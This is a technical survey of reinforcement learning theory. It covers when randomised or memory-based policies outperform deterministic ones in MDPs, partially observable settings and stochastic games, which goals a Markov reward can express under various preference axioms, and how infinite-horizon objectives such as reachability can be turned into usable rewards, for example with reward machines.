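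The baseline also covers an agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in but assigns a probability to each candidate. It still maximises a single expected payoff, so a deterministic policy that uses the history is optimal (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*).

### Several payoffs at once

Suppose an agent makes one irrevocable choice between the payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A deterministic policy gets one of these two pairs, whatever it remembers. A policy that flips a fair coin gets (1/2, 1/2) in expectation. If the designer wants to maximize the expected first payoff while keeping the expected second payoff at least 1/2, the best deterministic policy gets 0 on the first payoff and the coin-flipping policy gets 1/2.

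A limit on risk can also make a random policy better than every deterministic one. In *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2019) describe an investor with two plans. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10. The second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected profit of 8. If we raise the second plan's gain to 22, its expected profit becomes 9.4. Suppose the chance of losing 20 may be at most 15 per cent. A deterministic investor then has to take the first plan and expects 8, while one who chooses between the plans by tossing a fair coin expects 8.7 and has exactly a 15 per cent chance of losing 20. But that chance rises to 30 per cent once the coin has picked the second plan, which the designer may not have intended.

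When the choice recurs, an agent can use memory to do some of the balancing. If it chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step and we take long-run averages, alternating gives (1/2, 1/2) on every run. This is better on both payoffs than always taking a third option worth (0.4, 0.4). Li and Czarnecki credit White with showing in 1982 that, more generally, a deterministic policy with memory can beat a positional one on some objectives and lose on none. They also report a 2006 result by Chatterjee and colleagues that, if all payoffs have the same discount factor, memoryless randomised policies can achieve every trade-off that no policy improves on.

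We can see why by looking at how the agent divides its discounted time. Let

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t. Every expected discounted sum is a weighted sum of these shares, with the rewards as weights. A memoryless policy that takes a in s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b, has the same shares as the original policy and therefore the same value for every payoff. If the payoffs have different discount factors, each has its own shares, and a single memoryless policy may not match them all.

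The shares also show how much randomness is enough. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* uses a linear programme to maximise one expected payoff under limits on m others. The shares satisfy one linear equation for each of the n states, which balances the flow into the state against the flow out of it, and the limits add m linear inequalities. If the programme has an optimal solution, it has one with at most n + m non-zero variables. Each state the agent visits needs at least one of these, so at most m are left for extra actions. With a single limit, the agent has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

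Main and Randour consider more general payoffs. Their agent picks one of several deterministic policies at random at the start and keeps to it. If d payoffs have finite expectations under every policy, mixing d + 1 deterministic policies is enough to obtain any vector of expected payoffs that some policy obtains. By the averaging argument, each such vector is an average of vectors obtained by deterministic policies, and by Carathéodory's theorem, the average needs at most d + 1 of them. In the plane, for example, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. If no policy can improve one payoff without lowering another, the vector lies on the boundary of the set of obtainable vectors, and d policies are enough. If expectations can be infinite, d + 1 policies can still approximate any obtainable vector.

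In Main and Randour's example, a commuter can cycle or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants a more than 90 per cent chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey time below 27. No deterministic policy achieves both, but the commuter can achieve them by choosing at random, before setting out, between two policies: always waiting for the train, or giving up on it after two attempts and cycling.

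A strict ranking of the payoffs makes randomness unnecessary. Main and Randour prove that if the second payoff matters only when the first is tied, and so on, then for every random policy some deterministic policy is at least as good, again assuming finite expectations. The same holds for a weighted sum of the payoffs, since this is a single payoff. (No choice of weights makes (1/2, 1/2) better than both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is one of the limits of scalar rewards.)

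### States that look alike

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. The averaging argument still applies if the agent can use its whole history of observations and actions. It doesn't help a memoryless agent, because the deterministic policy it yields may need memory.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives the standard example. We can picture it as two adjoining rooms that look the same to a robot. In the left room, going right takes the robot to the other room and earns a reward of R, while going left makes it bump into the wall and earns −R. In the right room, the directions are reversed.

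A robot that always goes right earns R at most once and then bumps into the wall forever. A robot that tosses a fair coin earns 0 on average at every step. A robot that alternates between left and right may lose R on its first move but earns R at every later step. The robot can tell which room it is in from its last move, since going right leaves it in the right room whether or not it hits the wall. The discounted sums below are for R = 1 and γ = 0.9, and some depend on the starting room.

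| Policy | Reward per step in the long run | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | R | 10 |
| Alternates | R | 8 or 10 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes the same way | −R | −8 or −10 |

We can make the gaps between these policies as large as we like by increasing R. So a random memoryless policy can be far better than every deterministic one and still be far worse than a policy with one bit of memory.

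Q-learning can go wrong here because it looks for a single best action for each observation. Singh and colleagues work out what its estimates converge to if the agent explores with a fixed random policy. If the robot explores by flipping a fair coin, each direction earns R as often as it loses R, so both estimates tend to 0. A robot that then settles on one direction loses R at almost every step.

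Hidden states can also make the best memoryless policy depend on how the run starts. Suppose two starting observations lead to the same third observation, and the better action there depends on where the run started. No memoryless policy is then best from both starting observations, as Singh and colleagues show with an example of this kind.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) proves that an optimal memoryless policy needs to randomise only at observations that fit more than one state. If there are u such observations and m actions, the policy needs at most u(m − 1) actions in total beyond the one it needs at each observation. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) tightens this bound by showing that the policy needs at most k actions at an observation that fits k states.

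The proof for discounted rewards starts from an optimal memoryless policy and an observation shared by k states. Let Qᵢ(a) be the value of taking action a in the ith of these states and then following the policy. We look for new action probabilities q that make Σ q(a)Qᵢ(a) at least as large as under the current policy in all k states. Maximising this sum for one state, subject to the conditions for the other k − 1, is a linear programme. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which makes k conditions, so there is a solution with at most k non-zero probabilities. Switching to these probabilities doesn't lower the value of any state. When k is 1, the agent needs only one action for that observation, as in an ordinary MDP.

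An agent without memory may need to randomise over all k actions. Montúfar and colleagues give an example, which we take here with k = 4. A robot moves among four rooms that look alike and have the same four buttons, but a different button is correct in each room. Pressing the correct button gives a reward of 1 and sends the robot to a random room. Pressing a wrong one gives −1 and leaves the robot where it is. If the robot never presses one of the buttons, it eventually gets stuck in the room where that button is correct, and its average reward is −1. If it presses all four with equal probability, it needs four attempts per success on average, so its long-run average reward is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, which is the best a memoryless policy can do. A robot that remembers which buttons it has tried needs 2.5 attempts on average and averages −0.2, while one that recognises the rooms averages 1.

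The best memoryless policy may use actions that wouldn't be best if the agent knew the state. Montúfar and colleagues describe two states that the agent can't tell apart, where the best action in each is disastrous in the other. A third action carries a moderate penalty in both but leads to a safe state with a large reward, so the agent may do best to take it.

The bound also holds for long-run averages, provided that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. Otherwise there may be no optimal memoryless policy. Suppose an agent starts in the first of two rooms that look alike to it. In the first room, action a earns nothing and leaves it there, while b takes it to the second. In the second, a earns 1, b earns nothing, and the agent stays there whatever it does. If it takes b with probability p > 0, it reaches the second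 room almost surely and averages 1 − p. If p = 0, it never gets there and averages 0. Memoryless policies can therefore average as close to 1 as we like, but none attains 1. Discounted sums do have an optimal memoryless policy, which for γ = 0.99 takes b with probability 1/11.

Montúfar and colleagues also use a maze in which a robot senses only the walls next to it. Every deterministic memoryless policy fails there, because cells that need opposite moves look the same. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) computes a policy for a maze of this kind that chooses each direction with probability close to 1/2 in the ambiguous cells. The policy is deterministic where the observation identifies the cell or all cells with that observation need the same move.

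### Moves made at the same time

In matching pennies, the agent and the opponent each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The agent gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. An opponent who knows the agent's deterministic strategy can always choose the opposite side, so that strategy guarantees only 0. This remains true if they repeat the game forever and the agent bases each choice on all the earlier rounds. The agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 in each round by flipping a fair coin to choose.

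For each strategy of the opponent, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as the coin, but which one depends on the opponent. When the players take turns, determinacy guarantees a single deterministic strategy that works against every opponent, but there may be no such strategy when they move at the same time.

An adversary's choice of an unknown environment can be a game of this kind. Suppose an adversary puts a prize behind one of two doors, where it stays. An agent opens one door at each of T steps and gets a reward of 1 each time it finds the prize. A deterministic agent may start with the wrong door and then switch, so it can guarantee only T − 1. An agent that picks its first door by flipping a fair coin can guarantee T − 1/2 in expectation. After the first step, it knows where the prize is and no longer needs to randomize.

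Kleine Buening and colleagues study the general problem, in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over MDPs without seeing the agent's policy. For a finite set of MDPs with finitely many steps, they prove that the agent's best guarantee is the same even if the adversary picks after seeing the policy, as long as it can't see how the coin lands. Since an adversary with a free choice might pick an MDP where all rewards are 0, they mostly measure regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the actual MDP. With the two doors, the largest expected regret is 1 for a deterministic agent and 1/2 for one that tosses a coin.

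### The Big Match

Gillette introduced the Big Match, a game, in 1957. At every step, the agent chooses "stop" or "continue" while the opponent simultaneously chooses "left" or "right". Once the agent stops, neither player chooses again, and the reward is fixed for all later steps.

| Agent's choice | Opponent chooses left | Opponent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 now and forever | 0 now and forever |
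| Continue | 0 at this step | 1 at this step |

The opponent can hold the agent's expected average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every step. Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that the agent can guarantee an expected average as close to 1/2 as it likes. But no memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, guarantees more than 0. If the agent never stops, the opponent always plays left and the average is 0. If the agent stops with a fixed positive probability at each step, the opponent always plays right, so the agent almost surely stops and then gets 0 forever.

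Knowing the time doesn't help the agent, according to *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019). Suppose the agent's probability of stopping depends only on the number of steps so far. The chance that it stops after step n tends to 0 as n grows. The opponent picks an n for which this chance is below ε, then plays right for the first n steps and left from then on. The agent's average is 1 if it stops after step n and 0 if it stops earlier or never stops, so its expected average is below ε.

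Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy also depends on the opponent's past moves. The agent fixes a whole number M and keeps track of k, which is M plus the number of times the opponent has played right minus the number of times it has played left. At each step the agent stops with probability 1/(k + 1)². It is therefore more likely to stop when the opponent has often played left, and certain to stop when k reaches 0.

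To see why this works, score a run as 1 if the agent has stopped on a left, 0 if it has stopped on a right, and 1/2 if it hasn't stopped yet. Let w(k) = k/(2(k + 1)). If the opponent plays right, the agent either stops with a score of 0 or continues with k + 1, and

(1 − 1/(k + 1)²) · w(k + 1) = w(k).

If the opponent plays left, the agent either stops with a score of 1 or continues with k − 1, and

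1/(k + 1)² + (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) · w(k − 1) = w(k).

Induction on the number of steps shows that the expected score is always at least w(M), whatever the opponent does. If the agent never stops, the lefts never outnumber the rights by M or more, so its long-run average is at least 1/2. The agent's expected average is therefore at least w(M), which is 0.45 for M = 9 and 0.495 for M = 99.

The count k can grow without limit. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) reports that neither a clock nor a finite automaton is enough if a single strategy has to be nearly optimal for all discount factors close to 1. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that even a clock together with a fixed number of memory states fails if the opponent can see the memory. By contrast, players who take turns need neither memory nor randomness in average-reward games on finite arenas.

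For discounted sums, memoryless randomised strategies are enough even when the players move at the same time. We can use Shapley's equation for the values again, but at each state we replace the maximum or minimum by the value of a small matrix game. This value can't change by more than the largest change in the matrix entries, so the update is still a contraction. In the Big Match, with discounted sums scaled by 1 − γ, the value is 1/2 for every γ. The optimal strategies in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) are a fair coin for the opponent and, for the agent, stopping at each step with probability

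(1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

This is 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99, and it tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. In the limit the agent never stops, which guarantees an average of only 0. So the limit of optimal discounted strategies can be useless for the average, even though the discounted values tend to the right number.

### Tossing once or at every step

An agent can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it picks a deterministic strategy at random at the start and never randomises again. With a behavioural strategy, it draws an action at random at each step. For an agent without memory, the difference can be large:

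| Situation | Picks one positional strategy at the start | Tosses a coin at every step |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Two rooms that look alike, long-run average | −R | 0 |
| Repeated matching pennies, guaranteed average | 0 | 1/2 |

In repeated matching pennies, an agent that always shows the same side gives away its choice in the first round.

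An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it knew or did. For such an agent, Kuhn's theorem guarantees that every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that produces the same probabilities of runs against every opponent, and vice versa. To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, we let the agent take each action with the probability that a deterministic strategy drawn from the mixture would choose it, given that the strategy fits the history so far. For example, if the mixture is half "always a" and half "always b", the agent tosses a coin at the first step and then repeats its first action. To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, we draw all the random numbers in advance, as in the averaging argument.

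*Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that the theorem fails for finite memory. On the two loops, an agent that tosses a coin at every step can produce infinitely many different runs, while a mixture of finitely many deterministic strategies can produce only finitely many. An equivalent mixture must therefore include infinitely many strategies, most of which need infinite memory because their sequences never settle into a repeating pattern.

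A mixed strategy can still be converted into a behavioural one, but this can take much more memory. Suppose the mixed strategy has m memory states and chooses its starting state at random from i of them. For each possible starting state, the behavioural version that Main and Randour construct tracks what the current memory state would be and whether the agent's own moves have ruled out that start. This takes up to (m + 1)ⁱ memory states, and Main and Randour prove that exponential growth in i is sometimes unavoidable.

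The memory updates can be random as well. Main and Randour show that strategies with random updates and either a random starting state or random actions can do everything that strategies with all three can do. Some of these strategies have no equivalent without random updates, but random updates alone can't reproduce every strategy with a random starting state and random actions.

The difference also matters to the other player. In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2025) consider opponents whose moves depend only on the current state and the last K steps. If the agent knows such an opponent's strategy, it faces an MDP whose states include those K steps, so under discounting it has a deterministic best response that also depends only on the current state and the last K steps. But if the opponent picks one of several such strategies at random at the start, the agent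 may have to work out which one it is facing. Zhu and Lin prove that the best response may then depend on more than any fixed number of past steps, and that it is hard to compute.

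## Which goals can a Markov reward express?

A designer who uses reinforcement learning usually has to state the goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of these numbers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine this hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

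Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and on what the reward may depend on. The standard choice is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition.

### A test from positional policies

In a finite MDP, a discounted Markov reward always has an optimal positional policy. If a criterion needs memory or randomness in that MDP, every positional policy fails it, so any such reward on the same states makes at least one failing policy optimal. For example, no Markov reward on the two loops expresses "see both a and b infinitely often", whatever the discount factor. If the loops have different rewards, the only optimal policy repeats the better loop forever. If they have the same reward, every policy is optimal, including "always a".

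A second test concerns how choices in different states combine. A positional policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when its action in each state attains the maximum in the equation for the values. The reward therefore determines a set of best actions for each state, and choosing any action from each set gives an optimal policy.

Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms. Each room has a red and a blue door, and both doors lead to the other room. The task is to use the same colour in both rooms, either red or blue. If a Markov reward makes "always red" and "always blue" both optimal, then both doors are optimal in both rooms, so using red in one room and blue in the other is optimal too.

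Making one of the good policies slightly better than the other doesn't help. If the robot starts in room 1 and uses door x there and door y in room 2, its discounted sum is

(r₁(x) + γr₂(y)) / (1 − γ²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two rooms. If we add the sums for red–red and blue–blue, we get the same total as for red–blue and blue–red, because both totals contain each of the four rewards once. So the two good policies can't both beat the two bad ones.

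### Tasks as sets of policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues study such cases systematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A designer chooses a reward to express a task to a learner, who maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards from a fixed starting state. The task can be a set of acceptable positional policies, a partial order of positional policies, or a partial order of trajectories of a given length. For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do.

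*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for sets of policies as if every finite environment had a set that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving them reward 1 and all others reward 0.

Alice may want every acceptable policy to be optimal, or she may only want each one to be better than every unacceptable policy. The difference matters even for simple objectives. Suppose a robot must reach a dock. It starts in one of two rooms at random, and from each it can go to the dock or to the other room. It fails only if its policy is to change rooms every time, so three of its four positional policies are acceptable. If all three are optimal, both actions are optimal in both rooms, so the fourth policy is optimal too. But a reward of 1 for docking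 makes all three better than the fourth, because their discounted sums are positive and the fourth's is 0.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it computes how each policy divides its discounted time among the states, which turns Alice's requirements into linear equations and inequalities for the rewards. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because we can turn any optimal policy into any other by changing one state at a time, in a suitable order, without losing optimality. So if any unacceptable policy were optimal, one of these neighbours would be optimal too. If the reward may take only finitely many values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

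Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them. The proportion of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

The algorithm can also search for one reward that works in several environments with the same states and actions. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task has a suitable reward for each environment on its own.

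### From policies to preferences

If a goal is a single positional policy, the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the designer can give reward 1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies at all. An agent would then only have to carry out the policy that defines its goal, which seems to require too little intelligence. They also criticise an example from Abel and colleagues in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but both lead to the same events.

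Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as an ordering of all policies. They do so because the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, since a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal one.

Bowling and colleagues instead start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any environment. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, at every time step from some point on, its distribution over histories up to that step is at least as good as the other's.

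### Five axioms for a Markov reward

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
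- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when we can give each history h a number u(h) such that the better distribution is always the one with the higher expected u. We can then define the reward for a transition t that follows history h as u(ht) − u(h), so that the rewards add up to u. But this reward depends on the whole history, and with only two possible transitions at each step, there are over a million histories of 20 steps.

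For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of u, it requires that

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

for every step t and all A and B, where tA means that t happens first and A follows. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. So a first step may shrink all later differences by the same factor, but it can't reverse them. (The axiom itself doesn't mention u. It requires indifference between two lotteries, one that gives tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and one that gives tB with the same probability and otherwise A.)

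Now let B be the empty history, with u = 0, and write r(t) for u(t). The equation becomes

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is a discounted sum whose discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have such a reward and discount exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. The standard discounted sum also requires γ(t) to be the same for every step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's corresponding axiom, memorylessness, requires only that a shared past never changes which of two continuations is better. The past may still enlarge the difference between them. Suppose a delivery robot can pick up a trailer that doubles the worth of everything it delivers afterwards. The trailer doubles the differences in worth between later plans without changing their ranking. The designer therefore needs two numbers for each step, a reward and a positive multiplier for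 everything that follows. If the resulting sums converge, there is still an optimal policy without memory.

The table shows how each further condition simplifies the utility of a step t followed by A, or of a whole path.

| Condition, added to the first four axioms | Utility |
|---|---|
| none | any number for each whole history |
| memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(A), with m(t) > 0 |
| temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(A), with 0 ≤ γ(t) ≤ 1 |
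| additivity: the past doesn't change the size of later differences | r(t) + u(A) |
| path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still represent ordinary discounting with a plain sum of rewards, because they treat discounting as a chance at each step that the process ends, as Shapley did.

### Reasonable preferences that break the axioms

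The two-door task violates temporal γ-indifference. After a red door, red is better than blue, and after a blue door, blue is better than red. One of these first steps therefore reverses the order of the two continuations, which no factor γ(t) ≥ 0 can do. Gimbert and Zielonka's monotone preferences also exclude such reversals.

The rule for comparing policies excludes even "see a infinitely often", which needs no memory. Suppose that, on the two loops, all runs with infinitely many a's were equally good and better than all others. If the agent keeps taking b, its history must at some point become strictly worse than the all-a history of the same length, because a run with only finitely many a's is worse than aaa…. The agent then takes a once, returns to b until its history is strictly worse again, and repeats this forever. The resulting run has infinitely many a's, but its history is strictly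 worse than that of aaa… infinitely often, so the two runs aren't equally good.

A limit on risk violates independence. For the investor in the earlier example, the first plan is better than the second because the second exceeds the limit. Independence would then require the first plan to be better than a half-and-half mixture of the two, but the mixture is better because it is within the limit and has a higher expected profit.

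Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, which is different from being equally good, but a designer who writes a Markov reward has to rank them anyway.

Skalse and Abate study agents with several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on the expected discounted sums of these rewards only if a fixed weighting of the sums produces the same ranking. This rules out maximising the smaller of two expected sums. If one policy has expected sums (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), this objective prefers a coin toss between them, which has expected sums (0.5, 0.5), to either policy. No fixed weighting does, because it values the coin toss at the average of the two policies' values.

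A strict ranking, in which the second sum matters only when the first is tied, usually can't be expressed as a Markov reward either, even though an agent with such a ranking never needs to randomise. The ranking violates continuity. If the second sum has any positive weight, a gain in it can outweigh a small enough loss in the first, and if it has no weight, it can't break ties.

### Which kinds of caution can a reward express?

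An agent might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher expected total. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express this caution with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. This is because if two rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same way, one discounted sum is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

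A variable discount factor makes one form of caution expressible. Suppose rewards are never negative and the agent maximises the expected value of 1 − 2⁻ᴳ, where G is the undiscounted total. If the first step earns r and the rest earn H in total, then

1 − 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺ᴴ⁾ = (1 − 2⁻ʳ) + 2⁻ʳ · (1 − 2⁻ᴴ).

This has the required form, with new reward 1 − 2⁻ʳ and discount factor 2⁻ʳ, both of which depend only on the current step. The certain 5 is now worth about 0.97 and the gamble about 0.50. If rewards can be negative, 2⁻ʳ can exceed 1, and the agent needs Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multiplier. So *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* goes too far in claiming that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives.

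Independence does rule out a penalty on variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the mean of its total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and it scores 1. Without memory, its best policy is to always choose 1, which gives a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75.

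Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and propose adding the first reward to the state. A Markov reward can then express the best policy, but not the whole preference. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1, but a fair coin flip between them scores only 0.75, lower than either. Any expected sum of rewards would give the coin flip a score between the other two, whatever the state includes.

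### Does a richer state solve the problem?

In the two-room example, the designer can fix the problem by adding the last door used to the state and giving reward 1 whenever the robot uses a door of the same colour as the last one. Bowling and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Abel and others with repairing such examples this way, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also suggest adding information about the past. On this view, a Markov reward can express the goal, and the designer has merely described the environment with too few states.

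The opposing view is that this moves the problem into the choice of state. Someone has to know what the agent must remember, and the agent has to learn in a larger environment. Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on the whole history because the number of histories grows so fast with their length. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen state system, which makes their dependence on that choice explicit. If we started with a separate preference for each history, we would need more structure to compare plans across histories.

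Both views are compatible with the theorems, and the results on memory indicate how much memory must be added to the state. A finite amount is enough for every omega-regular objective, but not for the objective that b occurs infinitely often while the long-run average is exactly 1. Where a preference violates independence, as the investor's does, adding memory doesn't help.

Several rewards can sometimes replace extra states. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises it. In the two rooms, suppose the first reward is 1 for the red door in room 1, −1/γ for the red door in room 2, and 0 for the blue door in either room. The second reward is the negative of the first. If the robot starts in room 1 and both discounted sums must be at least 0, only the policies red–red and blue–blue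 qualify.

Skalse and Abate's modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the starting state", depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. In any one environment, the designer can penalise every step into a state with no way back. But a door may lock behind the robot in one building and stay open in another, so the same reward can't be right for both. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward expresses such a task in all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. The designer could add a "can still return" variable to the state, but this would require the same detailed knowledge of the building, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

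### Rewards compared with other ways to state a goal

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal by which rankings of memoryless policies, including randomised ones, each can produce in every finite environment. Five of them can each express a task that the other four can't: rewards with a bonus for randomness, a nonlinear function of the expected discounted sum, long-run averages, linear temporal logic and reward machines. The most expressive of the 17 include arbitrary rankings of policies, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise these in general.

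Discounted sums and long-run averages can each express goals that the other can't. Suppose a robot goes through a door with probability p at each step, and earns 1 at every step once it is through. Its long-run average is 1 for every p > 0 and 0 for p = 0. A discounted sum changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for all p > 0, it has that value at p = 0 too. No discounted reward can therefore rank all p > 0 equally and above p = 0. Conversely, if the robot chooses once between two edges that lead to the same place, a discounted reward can favour one of them, but a long-run average can't. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, which is true only of some tasks.

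Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preference it produces to the sentence's meaning. They treat Bowling and colleagues' assumptions as one of several ways to connect the two. They cite an alternative from Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), in which the agent uses a running stock to make decisions and can aim to keep its return within a given range.

The choice also matters when an algorithm learns the reward from people's judgements. Subramani et al. and Skalse and Abate point out that most such algorithms fit a Markov reward to the data. If people prefer robots that use the same colour of door in both rooms, a Markov reward can't reproduce their ranking of the four policies, however many comparisons they provide.

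## How can an infinite-horizon criterion be turned into a reward a learner can use?

Even an objective that needs no memory can be hard to turn into a reward. Suppose a robot has to reach its dock. A shortcut takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.95, but otherwise drops the robot into a cellar with no exit. The long way takes ten steps and never fails. Reachability is positional, and the long way is clearly better. If the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at all other times, the two routes are worth

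shortcut: 0.95γ

long way: γ¹⁰

With γ = 0.99 the shortcut scores about 0.94 and the long way 0.90, so a learner that maximises this reward perfectly takes the shortcut. The long way scores higher only if γ⁹ is greater than 0.95, so γ has to be above about 0.994. If the shortcut succeeded with probability 0.999, γ would have to be above about 0.9999. So the designer needs to know the probabilities to choose γ, but people use reinforcement learning because they don't know them.

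### No discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that if the designer knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, there may be no discounted reward whose optimal policies maximise the probability of reaching the goal whatever those transition probabilities are. This is true even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

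For the proof, suppose the robot can either go through a door or wait in a lobby for a lift. If the door always leads to the dock and the lift never comes, only the door succeeds, so it must score higher by some margin. Then let the door lead to the cellar with a tiny probability, and let the lift to the dock come with a tiny probability at each step. Waiting is now the better choice, because it reaches the dock with probability 1 and the door doesn't. But both scores barely change, because waiting usually produces the same history as before for a long time, and with discounting, whatever happens later adds almost nothing to the score. The door therefore still scores higher.

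Using the long-run average reward avoids this difficulty. If the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step after it first reaches the dock, its expected average equals its probability of getting there, which is 0.95 for the shortcut and 1 for the long way. For safety, the reward is 1 at every step until something unsafe happens and 0 from then on.

### Where average rewards fail

Other objectives are also hard to express as an average reward. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, describe a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can stay at home or drive to the station, from which it returns home. Every successful run ends with the car at home forever, so its average is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves gets the same average but fails the objective. No Markov reward can therefore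 make only successful policies optimal for the average, even if the designer knows every probability.

This objective needs memory, but the one in the same paper's second example doesn't. A robot at a junction must pass a checkpoint infinitely often. Road A leads with probability p to a place where the robot passes a checkpoint at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Road B leads back to the junction, passing another checkpoint on the way with probability q.

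If p = 1 and q = 0, only road A succeeds, so the steps at the end of road A must have a higher reward than the short trip on road B. If p is slightly below 1 and q slightly above 0, the two averages hardly change, so the reward still favours road A. But road B now succeeds with probability 1 and road A only with probability p, so the designer would have to know whether q is exactly 0 to choose the right reward.

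### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the agent's transitions and produces its rewards. It has a starting state, a rule that updates the state after each transition, and a rule that computes the reward from the machine's current state and the transition. In the petrol station example, three states are enough to record whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. The car gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at home after exactly one visit, and 0 otherwise.

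On the product of the environment and the machine, the reward is Markov, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

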